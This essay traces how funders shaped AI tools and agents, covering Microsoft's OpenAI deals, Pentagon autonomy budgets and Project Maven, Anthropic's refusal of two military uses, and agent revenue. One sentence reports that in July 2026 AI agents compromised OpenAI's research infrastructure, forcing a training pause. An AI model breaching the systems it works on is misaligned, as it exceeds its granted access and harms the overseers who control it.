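### Microsoft refuses an agent

OpenAI was training agents to play Dota 2, a complicated team game, when Sam Altman, one of its leaders, asked Microsoft for much more computing power in August 2017. Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* quotes his estimate of the cost as "something like $300 million at Azure list prices". Jason Zander, who ran Azure, replied that the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million of extra revenue.

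In a January 2018 email quoted by TechCentral.ie, Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote that he couldn't tell how OpenAI's research "could help us get ahead". Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientist, had suggested a project on "extending human intellect with AI — versus beating humans". This was close to Licklider's old argument for tools, but Horvitz sensed little interest from OpenAI.

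Microsoft turned down the request, so OpenAI rented computers from Google for the same research. The refusal is weak evidence that Microsoft preferred tools, since Zander objected to the price.

### Why language models drew the money

OpenAI was also working on language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. The text already contains the right answer, so the model gets a correction at every word and needs no game or score. An agent that learns from a score can click for hours without earning a point. Text from the web covers nearly every subject, so a model that predicts it well picks up grammar, facts and some programming. People can then get it to answer a question or summarise a report by giving it a suitable text to continue.

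In an email of June 2019, Scott wrote that he had been "highly dismissive" while laboratories were competing over the "most impressive game-playing stunt". He became worried when they used the same computing systems to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Microsoft had needed about six months to train a version of BERT, even with Google's design to follow. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief, Amy Hood, to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI.

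Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the next month. Nadella later testified that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on language models more promising than other approaches. Gates had wanted Microsoft to develop its own.

Microsoft (2019) said publicly that its partnership with OpenAI would "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence". OpenAI (2019) said that it needed a great deal of capital for computing, but that building a product "would mean changing our focus", so it would license some of its technology to Microsoft instead. Scott gave more practical reasons in a memo to Microsoft's board, saying that Google was ahead and that Azure needed a customer whose work would show what kind of computers Microsoft should build. Hood expected most of the financial return to come from Azure's revenue.

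These documents need some caution because Scott was trying to get money approved, and a rival's lead was as useful to his argument as Japan's lead had been to Cooper's in 1983. Musk's lawyers also chose many of the exhibits to support their case. But Scott had little reason to invent his earlier contempt for game-playing agents, and the emails from 2017 and 2018 confirm that he felt it.

### Text in, text out

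OpenAI released its first commercial product in June 2020, less than a year after saying that a product would be a distraction. It was an interface that let other companies' software send text to GPT-3, a large language model, and receive a continuation. Developers could specify a task by including a few examples. OpenAI (2020) called the service "text in, text out" and said it was selling it partly because it needed funding.

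GPT-3 was a tool, since it wrote text and people or other software decided what to do with it. OpenAI reviewed each application before letting it go live, and listed a "human in the loop" among the features that could make one safer. In 2021 Microsoft's GitHub introduced Copilot, a coding assistant based on another OpenAI model. It suggested whole lines of code, which the programmer could accept, change or ignore.

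By then OpenAI had also given up robotics research. It made the decision in October 2020, but this became public only in July 2021. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* quotes Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, who said they had expected to "go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning". He had since come to think that training on large amounts of existing data was especially powerful.

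The turn to language models therefore owed more to a technical surprise than to a funder's preference for tools. In 2017 Microsoft refused to pay for much larger agent experiments at OpenAI. It invested in the laboratory in 2019, after language models had begun to work. The comparison isn't perfect, because OpenAI also created a company that year that could pay investors a return. But Google had already developed BERT, a language model, before Microsoft invested, and OpenAI's researchers were losing confidence in trial and error as a starting point.

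Corporate money still contributed to the surprise. Google's researchers had first tested the transformer, the network design behind BERT and GPT-3, on translation, which had obvious uses in products. Scott noted that the laboratories had built some of their computing systems for game-playing agents. Spending on agents therefore helped produce the new tools.

Funders had more influence over how quickly OpenAI turned its models into products. Microsoft and OpenAI built a supercomputer within six months of the 2019 deal, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. In early 2021, while negotiating for more money, Altman told Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Mira Murati, then a vice-president at OpenAI, testified that the company's most-cited goal for 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff they needed to reach it to justify Microsoft's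 next investment of up to $10 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

OpenAI remained interested in agents that use computers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* reports that developers codenamed the computer-using part of a later ChatGPT agent "World of Bits 2", after the web exercises in Universe.

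## 2007–2026: defence money for autonomy and for decision aids

The Defense Department asked for $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in fiscal 2024, according to Widder and colleagues. Companies spend far more, but the department's money still matters a great deal to some universities. Carnegie Mellon, which built Navlab for DARPA, gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the department.

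### What the Pentagon asked researchers for

Widder and colleagues studied the calls for proposals that defence agencies addressed to academics between late 2007 and late 2023. They downloaded 46,175 calls from a public government database and kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department. Keeping only the PDF files left 7,187 documents. They used software to search the text, find calls that were reissued under nearly the same title, and sort passages by topic. They chose only a small number to read closely, so the study doesn't show what share of the calls were for tools and what share were for agents.

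Their main finding is that funders and researchers shape each other's agendas, which they call "mutual enlistment". Researchers influence calls for proposals because officials borrow whatever methods are popular. In one series of calls, officials favoured control theory in the late 2000s, network science from about 2012, and AI later. In a social science call from 2013, officials changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm fashionable at the time.

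The influence also runs the other way. The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship funds "blue sky" research, but only if it relates to long-term national security needs. In 2016 its neuroscience topic was about helping soldiers cope with lost sleep and recover from brain injuries. Within a few years, officials mostly wanted brain research to inspire new kinds of AI, and brain implants and similar devices to connect soldiers to AI systems. Neuroscientists applying for the fellowship had good reason to describe their work in those terms, whether or not the research itself changed.

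The study also describes a habit it calls "one small problem", in which officials praise a method and then name a limitation that more research should remove. In 2021, for example, they credited reinforcement learning with "dramatic success" at games such as chess and Go, but were unsure that it would work on practical problems. Any honest call for research has to name something unsolved, so this habit alone doesn't show that anyone was overselling AI.

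Officials' growing tolerance for the flaws of deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, is better evidence. In 2017 and 2018 they complained of its "crippling fragility", and several calls for proposals forbade applicants to use it. From about 2020 they still listed serious weaknesses but treated the technology as inevitable. Some of this new confidence was reasonable because deep learning had improved, but one call in 2020 cited the success of self-driving cars on American roads when such cars were still in limited trials.

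DARPA's own calls included both advisory and autonomous systems:

| Date | Programme | What DARPA wanted | Who would act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | Mind's Eye | A camera that recognises events, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, and sends a text alert | A soldier |
| August 2021 | Learning Introspective Control | Vehicles, ships and drone swarms that adapt to events their designers did not foresee | The machine |
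| May 2022 | Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning | Trustworthy autonomous systems for surveillance, logistics, planning and command | Mostly the machine, under supervision |
| September 2022 | Environment-driven Conceptual Learning | Software that learns from an analyst while the two study images and video together | The analyst |

The same DARPA office issued the last three calls within 13 months. It was funding both autonomy and decision aids at once, much as the agency had in 1983.

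Officials often described the goal as "human-machine teaming". Widder and colleagues argue that this phrase reassures people that humans will stay in control of weapons while justifying more autonomy, because a machine needs some autonomy to be a teammate. They openly oppose American militarism, and one of them, Lucy Suchman, took part in the debates of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in the 1980s. Readers can check the calls for proposals they quote, but those calls don't show which projects were funded.

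Academic research is also a small part of the total. Basic and applied research together received less than 10 per cent of the Pentagon's research and development money in 2022. Much larger sums went to developing particular systems.

### Project Maven

Project Maven is the best-known decision aid of these years. The Pentagon started it in April 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google helped write software to pick out objects such as vehicles, but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested. The data-analysis company Palantir became the main contractor, and in May 2024 it won an army contract for Maven worth up to $480 million.

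The later version, called the Maven Smart System, supports most of the work between a sensor and a strike:

1. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and other intelligence on one map.
2. Its vision software marks objects that look like military targets.
3. A person checks them and decides which to put forward as targets.
4. The software suggests which aircraft or guns could hit each target.
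5. A commander approves the strike, and the system passes the order to a unit.
6. Analysts use new images to judge the damage.

Maven is a tool because people make the decisions in steps 3 and 5. A faster pace leaves them less time to think about each decision. An army targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, the average time per target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds.

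The pace was much higher in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many officers would have worked at the same time and could have prepared some targets long before.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in June that a person makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude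 had played in the strike.

If old records were the cause, the same mistake could have happened without AI. The navy's FRESH system also had bad records, but its users had time to check them. Staff who approve hundreds of strikes a day have much less time to look into a warning.

### Dogfights and Directive 3000.09

DARPA paid for aircraft that could fight by themselves. Its Air Combat Evolution programme built on an August 2020 simulator contest in which software from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The software had learned by trial and error, like DeepMind's game-playing agents. It had an unrealistic advantage because the simulator gave it its opponent's exact position.

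In 2023, AI software from the programme flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in California. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, but DARPA reported that they did not have to take over during these fights. The Pilot's Associate of the 1980s had advised the pilot, who did the flying. DARPA now wanted the aircraft to handle close manoeuvres while the pilot managed the wider battle.

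An aircraft that can do this is an agent, but not necessarily an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A weapon that attacks only the targets an operator has chosen is "semi-autonomous", even if it steers itself all the way.

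The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The Pentagon must also test the weapons in realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in an urgent case.

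The word "appropriate" gives commanders wide discretion. A person might exercise judgment by choosing where and when the weapon may attack, then let it find targets there. Critics of autonomous weapons worry about this, while the Pentagon argues that no single level of control suits both a missile defence system and a drone that searches for targets.

### Replicator and its successor

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years to counter China's larger forces. By 2025 it was "limping along", according to an opinion article in Defense One (2026). The article mentions criticism from Congress and the lack of a permanent home or steady funding. The Pentagon dissolved Replicator late that year and gave the work to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

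Requested budgets for such work grew quickly. The Pentagon made autonomy a separate category for the first time in its fiscal 2026 budget request, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. It requested $13.4 billion for the category. MeriTalk lists the main parts as $9.4 billion for "unmanned and remotely operated" aircraft, $2.6 billion for vehicles on land, at sea and under water, and $1.2 billion for software and making different systems work together.

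The category included remotely steered machines, as did the 2001 mandate for unmanned aircraft and vehicles. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) describes an analysis that searched budget documents for "remotely operated" as well as "autonomous". Only the $1.2 billion was clearly for software and integration, although many of the aircraft would have come with some autonomous functions.

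A budget request also doesn't guarantee a purchase. The Pentagon wanted $113.3 billion of its 2026 budget to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass one-off spending by a simple majority. This included most of the $789.4 million requested for prototypes of the air force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Only $111 million of that request was in the ordinary budget (Defense One, 2025).

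Congress passed a reconciliation law in 2025 that included money for defence. Almost a year later, the Pentagon had committed only half of that money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee dislikes funding defence this way, so it had a reason to point out the delay, but a department that suddenly gets so much money can be expected to spend it slowly.

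### What $54.6 billion would buy

For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for DAWG, which had received $225.9 million the year before. The new request includes work that other offices had been paying for, so the rise of more than 24,000 per cent calculated in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) is misleading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the request was for "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance.

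The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for the Defense Department, divides the $53.6 billion as follows:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned craft | 16.9 | 31% |
| Defending against other people's drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying drones under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| "Collaborative autonomy" | 4.5 | 8% |
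| Staff, exercises and other support | 4.3 | 8% |

Only the $4.5 billion is for software that would let machines work together. This includes "intent-based tasking", in which a person sets a goal and the machines work out how to reach it. Some of the craft in the first row would also be able to act by themselves, so the $4.5 billion, or 8 per cent of the total, is a minimum for autonomy. The full $53.6 billion would overstate the money for agents, because it also covers nets and interceptors for bringing drones down and containers for storing them.

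Without the defences against drones, the request comes to $39.2 billion, about three times the $13.4 billion of the year before. Even this comparison is rough, because the newer figure includes more support costs and the Pentagon calls it a multi-year investment.

In the same document, the Pentagon asks for $46 billion for computing centres and other AI infrastructure, nearly as much as for drones. Those computers could run Maven or control a swarm. Another $500 million would go to projects that include intelligence reporting and maintenance, which seem more like decision aids. The Pentagon gives no total for decision aids, so these budgets don't show how much it spends on tools compared with agents.

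Most of the drone money may never arrive. All $53.6 billion depended on a new reconciliation law, and DAWG would be left with $1 billion if the law failed, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). After the midterm elections, McDougall judged such a law "likely off the table" in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (2026). The government also began the financial year on temporary funding, which froze spending levels until 11 December, according to Hadley's *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* (2026).

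The Senate Appropriations Committee's own draft proposed $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG. That would be a large increase on $225.9 million, but it is also still a proposal.

In October Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, asked for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, describes this as separate from the $53.6 billion, but the Pentagon's document lists the $53.6 billion as reconciliation money too, so adding the two figures would probably count some of the money twice.

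The Pentagon seems to want large numbers of cheap weapons most of all. Hegseth spoke of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions later. Steven Marks, the general in charge of DAWG, complained that an enemy can attack a $2 billion ship with a $100,000 drone. Attack drones don't have to be autonomous, since a person can steer one into its target. But nobody can train a pilot for each of a million drones, so buying that many would give the Pentagon a strong reason to pay for autonomy as well.

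Pentagon officials appear to be serious about funding drones. Smith (2026) reports in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* that the Pentagon said in June it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drone spending if reconciliation failed. Actually making such cuts would be better evidence of commitment than any budget request.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

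Hegseth also wants a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes. He announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the target date for it to begin operating. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and choose a commander by 7 January.

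The command could give autonomy something Replicator lacked, a permanent organisation with a four-star officer to defend its budget. The army had no such office to defend the Autonomous Land Vehicle in the 1980s. However, Congress must authorise a new command, and the memo's only fallback is for the defence secretary to delegate his existing powers. The command's mission is also to build "unmanned capabilities", which again includes remotely controlled machines.

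### "Agentic" work from AI companies

The Pentagon also began buying general-purpose AI. In June and July 2025 it signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. It said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows" for a variety of missions, but did not specify how much the software should do before a person approves it.

OpenAI's examples were mostly office work, such as helping service members get health care and making sense of purchasing data, but they also included cyber defence. A program that collects records and drafts a report by itself is an agent while it does that work, though an officer may still make the final decision. The Pentagon could therefore buy a decision aid that used an agent to do the work.

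The $200 million figures are ceilings. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's contract, it had committed just under $2 million, about 1 per cent of that. The early contracts are better evidence of interest in agents than of heavy spending on them.

### Anthropic refuses two uses

Anthropic supplied Claude for classified work, but its terms still barred the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that its AI suppliers allow "any lawful use", and Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

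The Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, but it objected to a company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Officials feared having to ask a supplier's permission in a crisis, and pointed out that the armed forces already had their own laws and rules, including Directive 3000.09.

Amodei replied that the best AI models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets with no person involved. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which could assemble a detailed picture of anyone's life from data the government can legally buy.

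Both sides had a reasonable case. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how the country fights, but a supplier that knows its product is unreliable should not have to sell it for work where mistakes kill people. The directive would not have settled the disagreement, because it permits fully autonomous weapons once officials approve them.

Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

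OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. It accepted lawful use in general, but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Anthropic's refusal therefore affected the Pentagon's choice of supplier more than what it could buy. But replacing a supplier takes time, and Maven was reportedly still running on Claude when the war with Iran began the day after the deadline.

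## 2023–2026: investors and customers pay for AI agents

The Pentagon's AI contracts were small compared with the commercial market. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, 85 times the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon contract. A year earlier the figure was $1.4 billion. During that year, much of the work people gave Anthropic's model, Claude, changed from conversation to long tasks that Claude carried out by itself.

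### From answering to acting

A language model on its own can only continue a text. To make an agent, developers put the model inside an ordinary program that acts on some of what the model writes. The program runs in a loop:

1. The program sends the model a person's goal and a list of software it may use, such as a search engine or a file editor.
2. The model writes either an answer or a request, for example to open a certain file.
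3. The program carries out the request.
4. The program adds the result to the text, including any error message, and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model chooses the next step, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer or a person stops it.

A computer-using agent works the same way, with clicks and keystrokes as the requests and screenshots as the results.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade at the company that had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude looked through the running jobs, tried one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. With a chatbot, the engineer would have had to run every test and type in the result.

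The loop is easy to write, but early models often went wrong after a few steps. Companies therefore train models on whole tasks, using the same trial-and-error method as the game-playing agents of the 2010s. In programming, a model might try many times to repair faulty code on an isolated computer, with automatic tests replacing the game's score. This is expensive for long tasks, because the model may take hundreds of steps before it gets a single result.

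Unlike the agents in OpenAI's Universe project, a language model can produce plausible repairs from the start, so some of its early attempts succeed and it can learn from them. In March 2024, Claude could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, a newer version could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours.

### Who paid for each stage

At first, companies sold their models mainly as chatbots. OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month in February 2023. It launched its first computer-using agent, Operator, in January 2025 for subscribers paying $200 a month. Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, the next month, and OpenAI followed with Codex. Anthropic later added Cowork, an agent for office work.

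Anthropic's accounts show how the source of the money changed. The figures in the table come from Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese report on the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering, and 吕's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026), which covers the amended version. The computing costs for 2023 and 2025 are calculated from the percentages.

| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Share of revenue |
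|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | about $430 million | 1,056% |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | about $7.3 billion | 160% |
| January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | 57% |

In 2023 Anthropic spent more than ten dollars on computing for every dollar its customers paid. Investors made up the difference, and so paid for the chatbot stage and the first agents. By 2026 customers were paying more than the computing cost. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it could spend most of its investors' money on expansion.

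In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. It mainly blamed computing power bought at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under long contracts. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that can turn into shares, and the value of those notes rose as the company became more valuable.

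### How much comes from agents

MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue came from charges for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a smaller part from subscriptions. Huxiu puts the share billed by use at 83 per cent for 2025. That share includes more than spending on agents, because a customer can also pay by use for a single translation.

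Claude Code's own sales are a narrower measure. In February 2026 they were running at $2.5 billion a year, or 18 per cent of Anthropic's $14 billion total, according to AI Tool Briefing's blog post *Anthropic's $965B IPO*. The post also mentions a later share of 50 to 60 per cent but does not identify the reporting behind it. The 18 per cent probably leaves out much agent work, since other companies build agents on Claude and pay Anthropic by use. The true share is probably between 18 and 83 per cent, although the two figures come from different dates.

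The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes Anthropic's growth to a surge in demand from businesses for Claude's coding abilities.

### Charging for work

A company that charges by the token earns more when a customer hands over a larger job. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that work conversations that built an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. Building an app therefore used at least about 15 times as many tokens as an explanation.

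Heavy users of agents can spend far more than any chat subscription costs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research staff used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices customers pay. That daily amount would buy 30 months of the original ChatGPT subscription. Most customers would be more careful than OpenAI's staff, who don't pay for their own use.

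Anthropic has also started to compare Claude's work with what people charge. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates what each job would cost on a freelance marketplace, and finds that the average value rose 27 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. The company calls these estimates coarse.

Customers charged by the token still pay when an agent fails to finish the work, and an agent that fails for an hour can cost more than one that succeeds in ten minutes. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* warns that Claude Code can quickly become expensive and says some organisations have already pulled back. Competition also limits what Anthropic can charge. Discounts and price cuts on new models took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

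Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic has no plan to sell advertisements, so it depends on customers who will pay for what Claude does. An advertising business might have made short conversations more profitable.

### Paying for the computers

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Half of this, $447.5 billion, is due before the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. About $213.8 billion of the total is less certain because the commitments depend on conditions such as partners finding finance, or can still end before they take effect.

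Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion in the first year alone, which ends in September 2027. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, it would take in about $68 billion over the same period, and it also has to pay salaries and other bills. It therefore needs customers to use Claude more, and agents are an obvious way to achieve that.

But an agent also uses more computing than a chatbot, so it raises costs as well as revenue. It helps repay the commitments only if customers pay well above what it costs to run. In the third quarter, computing and infrastructure costs equalled 58 per cent of revenue, and the company's adjusted profit margin, which excludes items such as share-based pay, fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

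At least $269 billion of Anthropic's commitments will go to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, suppliers that also resell Claude to their own customers. All three sell cloud computing, so they have good reason to welcome software that runs on their computers for hours.

Commitments of this size are a more convincing explanation for why companies keep selling agents than for why they built them. Anthropic was much smaller when it released Claude Code in early 2025, with less than $5 billion in revenue for the whole year.

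### Agents as research staff

The laboratories also want agents for their own research. In 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. This system would carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it has reached that goal and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

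Anthropic has a similar plan and presents it to investors as a business advantage. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. Willison (2026) transcribed part of a video that Anthropic showed investors in November. In it, co-founder Tom Brown describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a company train the same model with less computing power. With a fourfold multiplier, training that used to take 100 units of computing would take 25. Brown expects that Claude will eventually find such multipliers "entirely by itself".

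These savings would be valuable even if small. If Claude made Anthropic's computers 10 per cent more productive, the company would in effect get about $7 billion of extra computing for the $69.8 billion it owes over the next year. The companies are unlikely to voice doubts about the plan in a sales presentation, but they have also published results from their own laboratories.

In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents researched whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The strong model performs better than its weak supervisor when trained on correct answers, and Anthropic measured how much of that gap the agents' methods closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of it in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent over 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose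 the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Wanting to speed up research is a stronger reason to build agents than needing revenue. A company can make money from a chatbot, but a system that waits for a person at every step cannot do much research while its users are busy. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so employees were building tools to help monitor the agents.

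People still direct much of the agents' work. When OpenAI's agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

Running so many agents has also delayed OpenAI's work. In July 2026 the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down part of its training system. For two weeks it paused trial-and-error training on the latest models it meant to release. Over the next few weeks, most of its related experiments tested new safety and security measures.

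In the amended prospectus, Anthropic added its own warning that it may soon reach a point at which AI doubles the pace of progress seen between 2018 and 2024, and that its safety work might not keep up. The company had not found that any existing model had reached that point.

### What customers delegate

Customers have less reason than the laboratories to want everything automated. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Businesses that have to reorganise will probably benefit more slowly than the agents improve.

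Anthropic's June report also includes a survey of about 9,700 regular users. Of these, 86 per cent said AI had made their work faster and 69 per cent said it had improved their work. Only 27 per cent said it had saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought. These are users' own judgments, and an employee who works faster doesn't necessarily make the employer more profitable.

The most quoted measure of AI use comes from Anthropic, which sorts conversations into "automation", in which Claude does a task with little input, and "augmentation", in which the person and Claude work together. Automation does not necessarily mean that Claude is acting as an autonomous agent, because the category includes requests such as "Translate this document", which a tool can carry out. In September 2025 Anthropic found automation in 77 per cent of business use through its programming interface,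 compared with about half of conversations on its chat site. By February 2026 augmentation made up 53 per cent of conversations on the chat site. PPC Land reports that automation also fell sharply in the business data, but links this to a change in how Anthropic classified the work.

The study that estimated freelance prices provides a better measure, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when the work is finished, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each instruction led to about ten actions by Claude, and a typical session had about four instructions. Most users were therefore directing an agent and checking on it fairly often.

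That average leaves out agents that run without a person in the conversation, which Anthropic says account for a substantial share of activity. It also covers users with very different results. Novices got about five actions from each instruction and experts about 12, probably in part because the experts gave more precise directions.

People also delegate longer jobs than they used to. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026 about 70 per cent of individual Codex users had asked for at least one task that would take a person more than an hour, and about 26 per cent had asked for one that would take more than eight hours. Another AI model made these estimates. Users were counted even if they had made only one such request, so the figures don't measure how much work people usually delegate.

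The product seems to affect how much people delegate. When people wrote a blog post or article with Claude through chat or Cowork, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session that produced a blog post had one human instruction. Anthropic also rated Claude's autonomy on a five-point scale and found it higher in Claude Code even when both products used the same model. A more capable model is therefore not the only reason for the difference, though people who want to delegate may simply prefer Claude Code.

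Users seem to want more than one kind of AI. When Anthropic asked users what they hoped the economy would look like in ten years, more than half described collaborating with AI on meaningful work. Just over half also hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs.

### Why software came first

Programming suited agents partly because its results are easy to check. SWE-bench, a standard test, gives a model real software and a bug report, and asks for a repair that passes the project's own tests. Models' scores rose from the low single digits to nearly perfect in two years. A company can use similar tests to grade millions of practice attempts without paying a person to read them. Programmers can also usually undo a bad change, so mistakes do less harm.

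These checks are far from complete. Anthropic found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat site. Its engineers had missed those bugs.

Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. Games are even easier to score, yet in 2017 Microsoft refused to pay for OpenAI's game-playing experiments on the scale OpenAI wanted. Code also had buyers, because programmers' time is expensive, many programmers already used GitHub's Copilot, and the laboratories themselves needed a great deal of software. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its own products and systems, up from a few per cent before Claude Code.

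Businesses also pay a lot for legal and financial work, but agents reached those fields later. OpenAI's engineers did most of their AI work through Codex by December 2025, while its lawyers, finance staff and recruiters switched around April 2026. This is only weak evidence that checkable results matter, since OpenAI had designed Codex for programmers. Still, no test shows within seconds whether a lawyer would accept a contract. Most likely, checkable results let coding agents become reliable first, and strong demand for software then persuaded companies to spend so much on them.

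Agents are now spreading to work that is harder to check. Between October 2025 and April 2026, writing and data analysis rose from about 10 to 20 per cent of Claude Code sessions. No automatic test can measure whether a report is good, so whoever asks for one must judge it themselves or trust the agent.

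## 2012–2026: whether incentives turn tools into agents

The argument over whether people will choose agents even when tools are available began years before coding agents went on sale. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell argued for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. The institute wanted to make sure that any future superhuman AI had goals compatible with human ones. Karnofsky thought that building such an agent would probably end in disaster, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent people had checked its design.

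### Google Maps as a model

Karnofsky preferred something like Google Maps, which gives each possible route a score and shows the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the advice. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive. His argument depends on these premises:

- Programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out.
- Most software already works as a tool, so advanced AI probably can too.
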